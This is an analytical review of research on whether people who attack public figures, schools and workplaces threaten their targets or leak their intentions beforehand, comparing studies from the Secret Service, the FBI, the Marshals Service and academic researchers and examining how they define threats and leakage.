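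Patterns can also go out of date. Fame was among the main motives in the original study, but Molly Amman of the FBI and the psychologist Reid Meloy found almost no desire for fame among 58 people who attacked public figures between 1995 and 2015. Meloy reports this finding in Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*. An investigator who had learned to look for fame-seekers would have missed most of these attackers.

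Defenders of threat assessment can reply that they use earlier cases to choose their questions but get the answers from the person they are assessing. If those answers show that a lonely, angry man has no target, plan or weapon, the investigator can close the case, whereas he would still match a profile until his age or marital status changed. This seems to me the best reason to prefer the case method, and it holds even though the method draws on group data.

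The method also depends on the assessor's judgment. Borum, Fein and colleagues concede that formulas do as well as clinicians or better across many kinds of decision. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while two clinicians may disagree. But they argue that nobody has a valid formula for targeted violence, and they cite a review of 58 data sets on predicting violence, in which formulas did better than clinicians over periods of a year or more but only about as well over shorter ones. Threat assessors mostly work with short periods. However, the evidence that structure improves judgment comes from studies of psychiatric patients, sex offenders and domestic abusers, and Reddy and colleagues cited no test of whether the Secret Service's questions improve judgments about planned attacks.

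Bias can enter before an assessor sees the case, because someone has to report it. A teacher who pictures a school shooter as a boy in a trench coat will tend to report boys in trench coats, so the profile that assessors rejected will still affect which cases reach them. Checking an informant's credibility may clear a student reported out of revenge, but only after an investigation. Outcome studies have since examined whether schools treat some groups of students worse than others.

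The harm done by a mistaken report depends on the response. *Legal implications of profiling students for violence*, a 2001 article by the lawyer Kirk Bailey, finds more serious constitutional problems when a school uses a profile to move a student into alternative education than when a profile properly supports a brief stop. Reddy and colleagues argue that a school whose aim is prevention can offer counseling or a mentor without first deciding that the student is dangerous. The Secret Service similarly said in its 2018 guidance for schools, quoted by CNA (2025), that school staff can handle the vast majority of reports with school or community resources. A mild response reduces the harm of reporting the wrong student, but it does nothing about a student whom nobody reports because he doesn't fit the profile.

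## Studies of people who attacked public figures

Most of the evidence that attackers seldom threaten their targets comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project, the Secret Service's study of 83 assassins and would-be assassins. Researchers have since counted threats in a later set of American attacks and in attacks on European politicians. These are all case series, in which researchers start with known attackers and examine their earlier behavior.

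### The 83 cases

Fein and Vossekuil found 74 attacks and near-attacks on public figures between 1949 and 1996, involving 83 people. Sixteen took part in six group attacks. The other 67 acted alone, and one of them attacked two public figures. Forty-three of the 83 carried out an attack. The researchers called the other 40 *near-lethal approachers* because they came close to the target without attacking.

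The president was the target in 25 of the incidents, other people under Secret Service protection in 14, and film, sports and media celebrities in another 14. The remaining targets were other national politicians, members of Congress, federal judges, business executives, and state and city officials.

The researchers gathered whatever criminal, court, social service, mental health and public records they could get on each of the 83 people. They interviewed 24 of them and relied on written records for the other 59. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the researchers asked prisoners how they had chosen their targets and prepared, and combined the answers with other sources. An interview can reveal plans that nobody else noticed, but a prisoner may misremember them or want to look better.

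Vossekuil and colleagues explain that the project concentrated on facts an investigator could have discovered before the attack, and was not mainly meant to answer scientific questions. Other researchers cannot easily check the results. For *Characteristics of Lone-Wolf Violent Offenders* (2013), McCauley, Moskalenko and Van Son asked for the case files so they could separate the lone attackers from the groups, but the project's researchers did not have the files and did not know whether they still existed. McCauley and his coauthors had to use the published totals, which don't entirely agree. Their paper gives the number who acted alone as 63, whereas the 1998 guide gives 67.

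### What they said, and to whom

None of the 43 people who attacked had sent the target a direct threat. Meloy (2011), in *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures*, gives a breakdown for all 83:

| What the person had done before the incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Spoken or written about the target | 77% |
| Made any threat about the target, whether direct, indirect or conditional | 63% |
| Communicated with the target | 23% |
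| Directly threatened the target or the police | 7% |

Seven percent of 83 is about six people. Some later summaries give 11% (nine people) for direct threats, but Fein and Vossekuil put the share below a tenth. The 63% figure is consistent with the 7% because it includes vague and conditional threats, regardless of who heard them. It is also close to Fein and Vossekuil's finding that two-thirds had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack.

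Most of these people had made some kind of threat, but very few had made one to the target or the police, so it is misleading to say that assassins don't make threats. More than three-quarters had never communicated with the target at all. Of the roughly 19 who had, as many as six may have made a direct threat, which is a fairly large share.

Attackers who told someone about their plans mostly told relatives, friends and colleagues. Others wrote their plans in journals or diaries. Few told a mental health professional that they were considering an attack. Police who read only the target's mail would have missed nearly all of this evidence.

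The two-thirds figure could be too low, since it includes only people known to have said or written something. An attacker may have confided in a brother who kept quiet. But after an attempt on a president's life, investigators ask everyone who knew the attacker what he used to say, and they turn up remarks that nobody would otherwise have remembered.

### Why they did not warn the target

The attackers' motives may explain some of their silence, since someone who only wants to be famous has no particular complaint to put in a threatening letter. Fein and Vossekuil identified eight motives, most of them personal, including winning fame, avenging a perceived wrong, drawing attention to a problem and being killed by the police. According to Vossekuil and colleagues, people chose targets who suited their motives, and not mainly out of hostility. One would-be attacker said that if he had not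 been in jail for trying to kill his target, "I would have voted for him." Many considered several targets and often settled on one because an opportunity arose.

This can't explain every case. McCauley and colleagues report that 67% of the 83 people had a grievance, and Fein and Vossekuil add that many of these grievances were against a public official or figure. Few of the people with such a grievance threatened the official directly.

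A simpler explanation is that a person who intends to succeed does not want to alert the target's guards. Meloy and Amman (2016) consider this the likely reason in *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015*. It is plausible, but the same people often told their friends, who could also have alerted the guards. Some may have trusted their friends, or not thought very carefully about secrecy.

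### Threats by people who were stopped

According to Meloy's summary of the project, none of the attackers had directly threatened the police either, so all six or so direct threats must have come from the 40 near-lethal approachers. If making a threat were unrelated to whether someone got as far as attacking, the chance of all six coming from that group would be about 1%.

Police work may partly explain the absence of direct threats among the attackers. Fein and Vossekuil suspected that prompt responses to threats kept many people from acting, and anyone stopped before approaching a target would not appear among the 83. The effect could be especially strong here because more than half of the incidents involved people whom the Secret Service protected. Someone who writes a threatening letter to the president is far more likely to get a visit from an agent than someone who writes one to a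 city councilor. If Fein and Vossekuil were right, ignoring threats because the attackers made no direct ones would remove that protection.

But Meloy also reports that 60% of the near-lethal approachers were delusional at the time, compared with 25% of the attackers. Delusional people may be more inclined to announce their plans and less able to carry them out, in which case the approachers might have failed even if nobody had read their threats. The published totals can't settle this, because they do not show whether the people who made threats were also the delusional ones.

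The sample is also small. If 7% of all people who attack public figures threatened them first, a study of 43 attackers would still find no threats about one time in 20. The project's result is good evidence that direct threats are uncommon before such attacks, but it doesn't show that they never happen.

### American attacks from 1995 to 2015

Meloy and Amman used news reports to update the project. They searched Google for terms that combined a method of attack, such as "stabbed," with a target, such as "senator," first without date limits and then for each year from 1995 to 2015. They left out attacks by intimate partners and large terrorist attacks such as those of September 11. Of the 62 incidents they found, 56 met their definition, which required the attacker to have shown both the intention and the immediate ability to cause potentially lethal injury. The 56 incidents involved 58 attackers.

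The researchers could establish whether the attacker had directly threatened the target beforehand in only 39 cases. Two had, which gives the reported rate of 5%. If none of the other 19 attackers had made a threat, the rate for all 58 would be about 3%, and if all 19 had, it would be 36%. The lower end is more likely, since a reporter who learned of a threat would usually mention it. However, local people such as courthouse clerks might remember threats that never reached a newspaper.

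Two reviewers coded every case separately, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The reviewers' agreement was generally good, but at first they differed over whether to record "no" or "unknown" when extensive press coverage did not mention something. They later agreed on a common rule. The choice can change the percentage considerably, because each "no" adds a case to the total by which the two threats are divided.

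The two exceptions were Robert Hoskins and Carl Drega. In April 1995, while Madonna was present on her bicycle, Hoskins told her bodyguard that he would slit her throat. Nine weeks later he came onto her property, and the same bodyguard shot and wounded him. Drega repeatedly screamed threats at Judge Vickie Bunnell from outside her office. She had ruled against him years earlier in a property tax dispute. In August 1997 he killed two police officers, drove to her office in their car, and shot her and a bystander dead. Neighbors had heard him firing his gun for the three days before the killings.

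Both men made their threats in person, and Drega had a long-standing dispute with his target. Even the project's researchers would have taken Drega seriously, because he kept going to the judge's office. Hoskins never reached Madonna, so the earlier study might have classed him as a near-lethal approacher. If so, Drega would be the only person known in either American series to have threatened a public figure directly and then carried out the attack.

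The low rate of threats is in one respect more persuasive than the project's. The most common targets were politicians, athletes and judges, many of whom presumably had much less protection than a president, so police work is less likely to explain why so few of their attackers had threatened them. On the other hand, some of the incidents hardly count as targeted violence. Meloy and Amman classed seven of the attacks as incidental to another violent crime. In another case, an athlete beat the baseball player Ty Hensley during an argument about signing bonuses. Someone who attacks during an argument has no plan to announce. Including such cases lowers the share of attackers who made threats but adds no evidence about those who plan.

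The study can't show whether behavior would have been a better guide, because the press reports had too little information for Meloy and Amman to code any of the eight warning behaviors except direct threats. They cite an earlier analysis by Meloy and Jens Hoffmann in which a majority of subjects had shown pathway behavior, fixation and identification, but it covered only 18 of the Secret Service's 83 subjects.

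### Attacks on European politicians and British royals

In the best-known study outside the United States, James and colleagues (2007) examined 24 people who attacked Western European politicians between 1990 and the early 2000s, excluding terrorists. According to Meloy, none of the 24 had directly communicated a threat beforehand. This matches the American finding for completed attacks, and the European cases come from several countries with different police forces and gun laws.

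The European attackers seem to have given fewer warnings of other kinds, though the two studies counted different things. Eleven of the Europeans, or 46%, had shown what James and colleagues called warning behavior, whereas 63% of the American subjects had made some kind of threat about the target. Warning behavior included posters, newspaper advertisements, leaflets, attempted lawsuits against the government and confused letters to politicians and the police, as well as telling friends about a planned attack. One person had tried to set himself on fire in front of the eventual victim's workplace. Some of these people kept up their campaigns for years.

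The list also includes threatening letters, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that nobody had made a direct threat. The letters may have gone to someone other than the eventual victim or been too vague to count as direct threats. A politician's staff would presumably want to know about them either way.

More than half of the European attackers gave no known warning of any kind. Officials who watched for both leakage and direct threats would still have missed them, unless they had noticed some other sign of preparation.

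The European attackers who gave warnings were more often psychotic than those who did not, with a correlation of 0.65 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Psychosis was also associated with attacks that killed or seriously injured someone, with a correlation of 0.49. In the American project, by contrast, delusions were less common among people who completed an attack than among those who only came close. The European cases suggest that it would be a mistake to assume from the American results alone that the writer of a deluded letter would never manage an attack. But there were only 24 European attackers, so a few different cases could have changed the correlations considerably.

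James and colleagues (2008) also studied 23 people who attacked members of the British royal family between 1778 and 1994. Delusions strongly influenced the motives of many of them. Of the 19 whose motives the researchers could identify, 63% were fixated on a cause, meaning an intensely personal grievance or quest for justice, as were half of the attackers of European politicians. Fein and Vossekuil had played down mental illness, but the difference is partly one of emphasis, since Meloy reports that 43% of their American subjects were delusional at the time of the incident.

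A person fixated on a cause may write to officials many times without threatening anyone. An assessor might still learn from his letters how long he has held the grievance, whom he blames and whether his tone is changing. Studies that start from letters instead of attacks are a better way to find out how often such people do more than write.

### Recent American attacks

Meloy and Amman's series ends in 2015, so it does not cover the attacks on American political figures from 2024 onward. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, Meloy and Amman (2024), in *American Assassins*, declined to discuss the case while the FBI was still investigating. They wrote that people who attack public figures typically do not warn the target or the police but do tell others. Investigators used to look for remarks to family or friends, they wrote, but attackers now mostly tell others on social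 media. They gave no figures for this, and the press reports used in their 2016 study had too little detail for them to count leakage. The move online is therefore an impression from their long experience of casework.

The attacker at the Correspondents' Association dinner allegedly left a note describing a plan to target Trump administration officials. Westwood, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Is the U.S. in a new era of political violence?*, called this "the exception, not the rule," and said some other recent attackers had given little explanation for what they did. The note would be a direct threat only if the attacker had sent it to the officials or the police, and leakage only if someone else could have found it before the attack.

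## Studies of attackers in schools, workplaces and public places

Many people who attack a school, an office or a shopping mall already know the place or the people in it. A student, for example, sees his classmates every day and has no bodyguard to get past. Researchers have found that most school attackers, and roughly half of adult public shooters, gave other people some sign of their intentions beforehand. It is harder to tell how many threatened the target, because some researchers count threats to the target together with remarks to friends.

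### School attacks

The Secret Service and the Department of Education began the Safe School Initiative after Columbine and first published its results in 2002. They examined 37 attacks that 41 current or former students carried out at American schools between 1974 and 2000 (U.S. Secret Service and U.S. Department of Education, 2004). The researchers worked from police, school and court records, and interviewed ten of the attackers.

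Seven of the 41 attackers (17%) had made a threat to the target beforehand, counting vague and conditional threats, so a principal who waited for the intended victim to report a threat would have heard about few of these attacks in advance. In 30 of the 37 attacks (81%), at least one other person, usually another student, had known that the attacker was considering or planning it.

The 17% of students who threatened the target is higher than the 7% among assassins and near-attackers, but both samples are small. If the true rates were equal, a gap this wide would still occur by chance about one time in eight. The initiative's finding on threats to the target is therefore broadly consistent with the assassination research.

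The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) covers 41 attacks from 2008 to 2017, each by one current or recent student. Local police supplied investigative files on 36 of them. The researchers knew too little about the backgrounds of six attackers, so they analyzed the behavior of the other 35. Twenty-seven of these (77%) had either threatened the target or told someone that they intended to attack. The share among all 41 would be between 66% and 80%, depending on how many of the six omitted attackers had done the same.

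The 77% includes both direct threats and leakage. For example, a 15-year-old girl texted a friend that she was going to shoot someone and go to jail. In the hour before she killed a classmate, she told another friend that she would make the victim feel pain, and showed her gun. The Secret Service's account mentions no warning to the victim, but the girl counts toward the 77% in the same way as a student who had threatened his victim.

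The merging makes another result easy to misread. About 90% of the attackers who had chosen specific people (24 of 27) "had made a threat," compared with 57% of those who attacked people at random (8 of 14). Some attackers did both and appear in both groups. Many of the 24 may have told only their friends and not threatened their victims. The groups may differ because someone with a grudge against a classmate has more to tell his friends than someone with no particular victim in mind.

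At least four of the 35 had made a direct threat toward classmates or staff that someone reported, and the school had referred the student to its threat assessment team. In one of these cases, 15 students reported a boy who had talked on the school bus about killing other students. The school suspended him for five days. The team interviewed his family, classmates and teachers, and an officer who checked his home for weapons found only paintball guns. The team rated him a low risk, and he later shot and wounded a classmate and a teacher.

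The researchers also sorted the behavior that had worried people, or should have, into ten kinds. The most common among these students was saying or writing something that communicated a threat or an intention to attack, at 83% when threats against people other than the target were included. Intense or growing anger followed at 74%, an unusual interest in weapons at 71%, and sadness or isolation at 63%. Plenty of harmless teenagers are angry or sad, and some also say violent things, but the researchers did not count how many do.

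Thirteen of the 35 attackers threatened the target or announced their intentions in the hour before the attack, and 19 did so in the two days before it. In 23 cases, at least one such communication or other threatening behavior drew no response. Some classmates thought the attacker was joking, or remembered that he had often said such things and never acted on them. Others believed they had calmed him down.

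### Active shooters

The FBI defines an active shooter as someone shooting people in a public place while the police or bystanders can still affect the outcome. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) covers 63 of the 160 such attacks that the FBI had identified between 2000 and 2013. Only eight of the attackers were under 18.

The study relied almost entirely on police files and included only cases whose files had enough background material, such as interviews with relatives or the attacker's own writings. Two researchers read and coded each file separately, then settled their disagreements with a third. The 63 attacks in the study killed more people on average than the 97 left out, and more often took place at a school or a house of worship. Detectives who interview more of an attacker's friends are likely to hear about more threats, so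 the study's rates of threats may be too high for active shooters in general.

Twenty-two of the 63 attackers (35%) had threatened or confronted their target. Another 23 had no target that anyone could have identified beforehand, and so had nobody in particular to threaten. Of the 40 with an identifiable target, 55% had threatened or confronted it, far above the rates for assassins and for the earlier school attackers.

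Silver and colleagues, however, used a broader definition of a threat. They included face-to-face confrontations meant to intimidate the target or make him fear for his safety, even if the attacker never said he would hurt anyone. An employee who corners his supervisor in a parking lot and shouts about his lost bonus might count. The researchers note that most of the direct threats were spoken, but their total doesn't separate confrontations from statements of intent. The share of attackers who said they would harm the target could therefore be well below 55%.

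Of the 22 who threatened or confronted someone, 21 did so in person, and only three used writing or electronic messages. Silver and colleagues think attackers avoid written threats because these bring police and tighter security. Another likely reason is that the attackers could easily speak to their targets. Seventy-three percent had a known connection to the place they attacked, often a current or former workplace. An assassin usually can't speak to his target easily, and if he gets close enough to threaten a president in person, he may be close enough to attack.

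Thirty-five of the 63 attackers (56%) had leaked an intent to commit violence: seven of the eight under 18 and 28 of the 55 adults. Eight people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the high rate among those under 18 matches the studies of school attackers.

Threat assessors generally prefer to look for attack-related behavior, but in this sample such behavior was often harder to see than leakage. Only nine attackers (14%) were known to have approached or watched the target beforehand, and only six (10%) were known to have researched the site. Silver and colleagues suggest that the others already knew the place well enough, and someone who works in a building can look around it without anyone noticing. Twenty-two attackers already owned a gun, apparently not acquired for the attack. Another 25 had bought one legally for the attack. An investigator could discover such a purchase, but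 it would not have alarmed the seller.

The attackers did take time to plan, as the pathway model predicts. In the 34 cases where the researchers could determine how long the planning lasted, 26 of the attackers had planned for at least a week. This is partly because the researchers excluded shootings that seemed spontaneous. Much of the planning took place in the attacker's head or in a private journal, so other people would have learned of it only if he told them.

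### Mass attacks and workplace attacks

The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers every attack from 2016 to 2020 that its researchers could find in which someone harmed at least three other people in a public or semi-public place. They found 173 attacks, carried out by 180 people. They used only open sources, such as news reports and published court records, so they probably missed some remarks that a detective would have heard about.

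Before the attack, 136 of the 180 attackers (76%) had said or done things that worried other people. The behavior of 102 attackers (57% of the 180) made someone fear for the attacker's safety, their own or another person's. Many attackers had made direct or indirect threats. But few of those who threatened the person or group they later attacked said where or when they would do it, and the Secret Service advises communities not to wait for such details before acting.

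One attacker had reportedly made a direct threat to kill a neighbor, and to kill her son while he was at school. The neighbor obtained a restraining order that barred the man from having guns. In November 2017, he killed his wife and then shot people in his neighborhood, around the town and at an elementary school. By contrast, a 20-year-old who attacked a shopping mall in May 2020 had no particular person to threaten. He wanted to shoot couples and people his own age, and he warned of the attack in a social media video, naming the mall, shortly before he started shooting.

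In 118 of the 173 attacks the Secret Service studied (68%), the attacker did not single out particular individuals. Silver and colleagues reported that 64% of their shooters had a target. The two samples contain different attacks, but the researchers also defined targets differently. The Secret Service counted attacks on random police officers or random members of a religion as random. Silver and colleagues counted a group as a target if its members could have been identified in advance. The definition affects the share of attackers who "threatened their target" because it determines which attackers had a target.

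In October 2026 the Secret Service published a separate report on workplace attacks. According to ABC News' *What perpetrators of workplace violence have in common* (2026), nearly three-quarters of the attackers had shown behavior of concern, including disturbing or threatening statements, stalking and strange conduct. The share is almost the same as in the 2023 report, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the 50 workplace attacks are a subset of the 173 attacks in that report.

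The new report shows how often domestic violence precedes workplace attacks. Lina Alathari, who heads the National Threat Assessment Center, told ABC News that 53% of the workplace attackers had a history of domestic violence, compared with just over 40% of all the mass attackers. In one 2017 case, a man shot and killed his estranged wife and a student at the school where she taught in San Bernardino, California. He did not work there. An assessor who classed this as workplace violence might treat a threat from such a man like one from a resentful employee, although a direct threat is a stronger warning sign between intimates.

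### What counts as leakage

The measured rate of leakage depends heavily on how it is defined. Silver and colleagues used a definition close to O'Toole's broad original, so their 56% includes someone who said he would like to be a sniper like a character in a novel. If we count only remarks about the eventual target, the rate falls to 40% (16 of the 40 attackers who had a target).

Hagy's *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage*, published by the research organization CNA in August 2026, applied two definitions to the same 319 people. All of them carried out terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. CNA's database leaves out Islamist attackers and anyone under 18.

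Under the narrow definition, an offender leaked if he gave a warning, made a threat or announcement, or used social media in connection with the attack. This includes posts made during the attack, such as a livestream, not just before it. The broad definition adds displaying extremist symbols and having a strong interest in firearms, mass violence, vigilante groups or another extremist. A man who wears an extremist badge and talks constantly about rifles has leaked in the broad sense even if he told nobody about a plan.

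Hagy found that every offender who claimed inspiration from an earlier attack had leaked in the broad sense, but these offenders were not significantly more likely than the others to leak in the narrow sense. A threat assessor therefore can't count on an admirer of past attackers to announce his plans. Offenders with an obsessive interest in mass violence also had a broad leakage rate of 100%, but only because the broad definition counts the interest itself as leakage.

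Under the narrow definition, offenders who wanted fame were about three times as likely to leak as the others, and those obsessed with mass violence were about seven times as likely. It makes sense that people who want to be known for an attack would claim it before or during it. In one foiled plot that Hagy describes, a Maryland teenager who wanted to be famous told a fellow hospital patient about a document setting out his plans, and that patient went to the police.

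Some of the association between fame-seeking and leakage may come from the way researchers learn about offenders. They often know that someone wanted fame because he said so in a manifesto or a post, and publishing a manifesto counts as leakage. An offender who wanted fame just as much but wrote nothing down would probably appear in the database as neither a fame-seeker nor a leaker.

Hagy also replaced missing information with the most common value for each item. This was meant to reduce the effect of uneven press coverage, but could have increased it. If the most common value was "no" for both fame-seeking and leakage, an offender who received little coverage would be coded "no" on both, while one who received a lot might be coded "yes" on both. Fame-seeking and leakage could then appear associated even if fame-seekers were no more likely than others to leak.

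Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States, 1966 to 2019*, found that nearly half of 170 mass shooters had communicated their intent beforehand. Those who had been suicidal or had received counseling were more likely to have done so, and the researchers suggested that this leakage may often be a cry for help. If so, a friend who hears such a remark may have a chance to prevent the attack.

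### How often attackers threaten first

The studies differ in whom they include and what they count, so the percentages in this table are only roughly comparable. "Merged" means the researchers combined threats to the target with other communications.

| Study | Attackers | Direct threat to the target | Leakage to others | Other concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Secret Service and U.S. Department of Education, Safe School Initiative | 41 students, in 37 attacks | 17% | Someone knew before 81% of attacks | 93%, including communications |
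| U.S. Secret Service, 2019 | 35 students | Merged: 77% | Merged with threats | 100%, including threats |
| Silver and colleagues | 63 active shooters | 35%, or 55% of those with a target; includes confrontations | 56% | 100%, including threats and leakage |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 mass shooters | – | Nearly half | – |
| U.S. Secret Service, 2023 | 180 mass attackers | Merged: "many" made direct or indirect threats | Merged with threats | 76%, including threats |
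| U.S. Secret Service, 2026 | Attackers in 50 of the same mass attacks | – | – | Nearly three-quarters, including threatening statements |
| Hagy | 319 domestic terrorists | Merged with narrow leakage | Narrow leakage about 3 times as likely among fame-seekers | Merged into broad leakage |

The last column has the highest percentages because concerning behavior is a broad category that includes threats. In the 2019 study, a student could count because of a threat, an angry outburst, a depressed mood or falling grades. Many harmless students would have qualified too, so the higher percentages don't make concerning behavior a better warning sign than a threat.

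Outside the assassination studies, the claim that attackers rarely threaten first is only partly true. Five in six of the student attackers in the Safe School Initiative did not threaten their target, but a clear majority had let someone know beforehand, so the claim is false for them if telling anyone at all counts as a threat. The claim is doubtful for active shooters who had a target, because more than half had threatened or confronted that person or group. Most of the assassins and near-attackers had also said or written something suggestive, so the settings differ most in what attackers say to the target.

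Part of that difference comes from Silver and colleagues' broader definition, but the attackers' motives probably matter too. For a third of the shooters they studied, the main grievance was something another person had done to them, such as a romantic rejection. For another 16%, it was something an employer had done. People with such grievances often argue with the person they blame, and some threaten that person. An assassin who mainly wants fame may have no quarrel with his target.

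The response to threats may also matter, as Fein and Vossekuil suspected in the case of assassins. In Silver and colleagues' study, someone told the police about a threat in only four of the 22 cases, and nobody told them about any of the leakage. If a prompt response stops some threateners, we would expect to find more of them among attackers where the police seldom hear about threats, and the figures fit this. The comparison can't prove that Fein and Vossekuil were right, because office workers and assassins differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that the low rate of threats among assassins holds for attackers in general.

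## People who threaten without acting, and people who act without threatening

Studies of attackers can't show how likely someone who makes a threat is to attack, because they leave out everyone who threatened someone and then did nothing. Other researchers have tracked what people did after making threats, and their results seem to conflict. Among people who sent worrying letters to members of Congress, those who made threats were less likely to turn up in person than those who didn't. But when Australian researchers followed 613 people convicted of threatening to kill, 44% were later convicted of violence within ten years.

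### Hunters and howlers

*Hunters and Howlers* (Calhoun, 1998) is a US Marshals Service study of threats and violence against federal judicial officials from 1789 to 1993. Calhoun divides the people who concern the courts into *howlers*, who threaten but do not act, and *hunters*, who set out to attack, usually without threatening first.

Some howlers do little but send messages. According to *Judging Threats*, an undated article about the Marshals Service's work, roughly 14% of all threats came from habitual threateners, who might each send 40 or 50 a year. The prisoner who wrote to a governor from a maximum-security cell would be a howler too. Hunters go through the steps of the pathway model, as Arthur Bremer did before he shot George Wallace. Calhoun said of their silence, "Typically, the person who really wants to kill someone won't announce it." According to *Threats, Approach Behavior,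 and Violent Recidivism*, a 2014 Canadian study by Eke, Meloy and colleagues, Calhoun concluded that the best sign of a coming attack on an official is suspicious behavior toward that official.

The Marshals Service's researchers looked up the outcomes of more than 3,000 threats received since 1980. In most cases nothing further happened, but 3.9%, or about one in 26, had a violent outcome. That could include violence against someone other than the judge, such as a witness in the same case, so the risk to the judge was lower than one in 26. However, including the habitual threateners makes the figure understate the risk from everyone else. If none of the habitual threateners' threats led to violence, about 4.5% of the other threats did.

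A database of threats can't show how many hunters keep quiet, because someone who attacked a judge without writing first would not be in it. Evidence about hunters has to come from records of attacks, and attacks are rare. Eke and colleagues cite a count of 63 completed and 70 attempted attacks on American justice officials between 1950 and 2012, or about two a year. In 2012 alone, the Marshals Service, which mainly protects the federal courts, responded to 1,370 complaints of threats and other inappropriate messages.

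The two labels are also hard to apply until a case is over. Carl Drega looked like a howler until the day he killed Judge Bunnell. An investigator who knows only that someone has threatened a judge and has not yet attacked can't tell which label fits.

### Letters to Congress and to Hollywood

Attacks on public figures are so rare that researchers can't usefully compare letter writers who attacked with those who did not. The psychiatrist Park Dietz and his colleagues therefore studied a more common event, the *approach*, in which the writer tries to meet the public figure face to face. *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Members of the United States Congress* (Dietz, Matthews and colleagues, 1991) used Capitol Police files to compare 43 people who had approached a member with 43 who had only written. The companion paper, *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to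 Hollywood Celebrities* (1991), compared 107 people who had approached with 107 who had not, using about 1,800 letters from the archives of Gavin de Becker, a security consultant to celebrities.

Among the people who wrote to celebrities, those who made threats were neither more nor less likely to approach. Among those who wrote to Congress, people who made threats were much less likely to approach. Dietz and Martell gave the percentages in their full report of the research in 1989:

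| Content of the letters to Congress | Approached | Did not approach |
|---|---|---|
| Any threat | 33% | 84% |
| Direct threat | 16% | 40% |
| Veiled threat | 21% | 49% |
| Conditional threat | 19% | 40% |
| Anonymous death threat | 2% | 19% |

The researchers chose the sample so that half the people in it had approached. In de Becker's archives the true share was 12%, and the Capitol Police files did not allow a similar count. If 12% is also right for Congress, then of 1,000 people who send worrying letters, 120 would approach and 880 would not. About 40 of the 120 would have made a threat, as would about 739 of the 880. So about 5% of the people who threatened would approach (40 of 779), compared with 36% of those who made no threat (80 of 221).

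The letters suggest that many of the people who approached saw the member of Congress as a possible benefactor, so it made sense to go and see him. These writers were mostly polite, and more than half wanted rescue, help, valuables or recognition. Seventy percent had delusions that someone other than the politician was persecuting them. The people who made threats more often saw him as an enemy.

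The way letters reached the police may also explain part of the gap. Congressional staff presumably forward most threats, but they may put a strange but polite letter in with the ordinary mail and forward it only after the writer has appeared at the office. The police would then have files on many threateners who stayed at home but on few polite writers who did. Threats would seem to make an approach less likely even if they had no effect. Dietz and Martell acknowledged that they had no way to measure the letters that nobody referred. Selective forwarding could also explain why the celebrity files showed no such gap, if the celebrities' staff passed on a wider range of mail.

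The comparison has two other problems. A letter handed over at the door can't predict that visit, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether people had written beforehand. So the share of people approaching Congress who had written before their first visit could have been anywhere from 23% to 88%. The records also contained too little about how the police had responded, which may have kept some threateners away.

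So it is doubtful that threatening a member of Congress makes someone less likely to approach them in person. It is much safer to draw the weaker conclusion that the lack of a threat is no reason to ignore a worrying letter, because this holds in both samples. Dietz and Martell still advised reporting and assessing threats, along with every other inappropriate letter or visit.

The psychologist Mario Scalora and his colleagues later studied far more of the Capitol Police's cases, 4,387 in all, in *An epidemiological assessment of problematic contacts to members of Congress*. Again, the people who approached were less likely to have used threatening language and more likely to have asked for help. They were also less likely to have complained about government policy. Chance is an unlikely explanation in a sample this large, but differences in which letters reach the police could still skew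 the results.

In *Written content indicators of problematic approach behavior toward political officials* (2011), Schoeneman, Scalora and colleagues found that threatening language was unrelated to whether people approached their targets. Those who approached had contacted their targets more often and in more ways, and were more likely to have criminal records and signs of serious mental illness. The medium of a threat may also matter. Mind Hacks' *Serious threats distinguished by style over substance* (2008) describes an earlier comparison of 301 letter cases and 99 email cases involving Congress, in which the letter cases were more likely to lead to an approach. Writing and posting a letter takes more effort than sending an email, which may discourage people who are only briefly angry.

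Some statements predicted an approach. In the 2011 study, people who wrote that they intended to approach were more likely to do so. People who wrote that they wanted a face-to-face meeting were also more likely to approach in both of Dietz's samples. These writers had announced the act the researchers were counting. Someone who threatens to kill a senator has announced a different act, and could mean it without ever asking to meet.

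Among people who wrote repeatedly to celebrities, desperation in the latest letter raised the odds of an approach by as much as four times, whereas anger lowered them. An assistant who sorts the mail by how frightening it is might therefore wrongly rank angry letters above desperate ones.

### Approach and attack

An attacker nearly always has to get close to the target, but most people who get close do not attack. In Dietz and Martell's samples, most offenses committed during approaches were trespassing or disorderly conduct, but about five of the 43 people who approached members of Congress were unlawfully carrying weapons. Dietz and Martell believed that security precautions had prevented some tragedies, so the minor offenses may understate the danger.

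These studies counted approaches, not attacks, so they don't show whether a threat makes an attack more likely. In the example of 1,000 letter writers, people who had made no threat were about seven times as likely to approach as people who had. But if a threatener who approached were ten times as likely to attack as a polite visitor seeking help, threateners would still be more likely to attack overall. None of the letter studies measured how often each kind of visitor attacked. There is some reason to doubt that the ratio is so high, because none of the 43 attackers in the Secret Service's study of assassination had directly threatened the target.

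Eke and colleagues studied approaches and violence by 86 people whom a police unit in Ontario had recorded in 2011 for threatening or harassing judges, prosecutors, police officers and other justice officials. Forty-seven had made a direct, veiled or conditional threat, and the other 39 had sent disturbing messages without one. Fifteen percent of the threateners had approached the official or tried to, compared with 26% of the others. Eke and colleagues write that a threat reduced the risk of an approach, but a gap of this size would often arise by chance in such a small sample (p = 0.21).

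The researchers then followed the same people for about two years and found the opposite pattern for violence. Twelve of the 47 threateners (26%) committed a new violent offense, compared with three of the 39 others (8%). The odds of violence were about four times as high for threateners, but because only 15 people were violent, the true figure could be anywhere from barely above 1 to about 17. None of the violence was against the official in the original case. Most of it was domestic assaults, fights with other men and attacks on fellow inmates.

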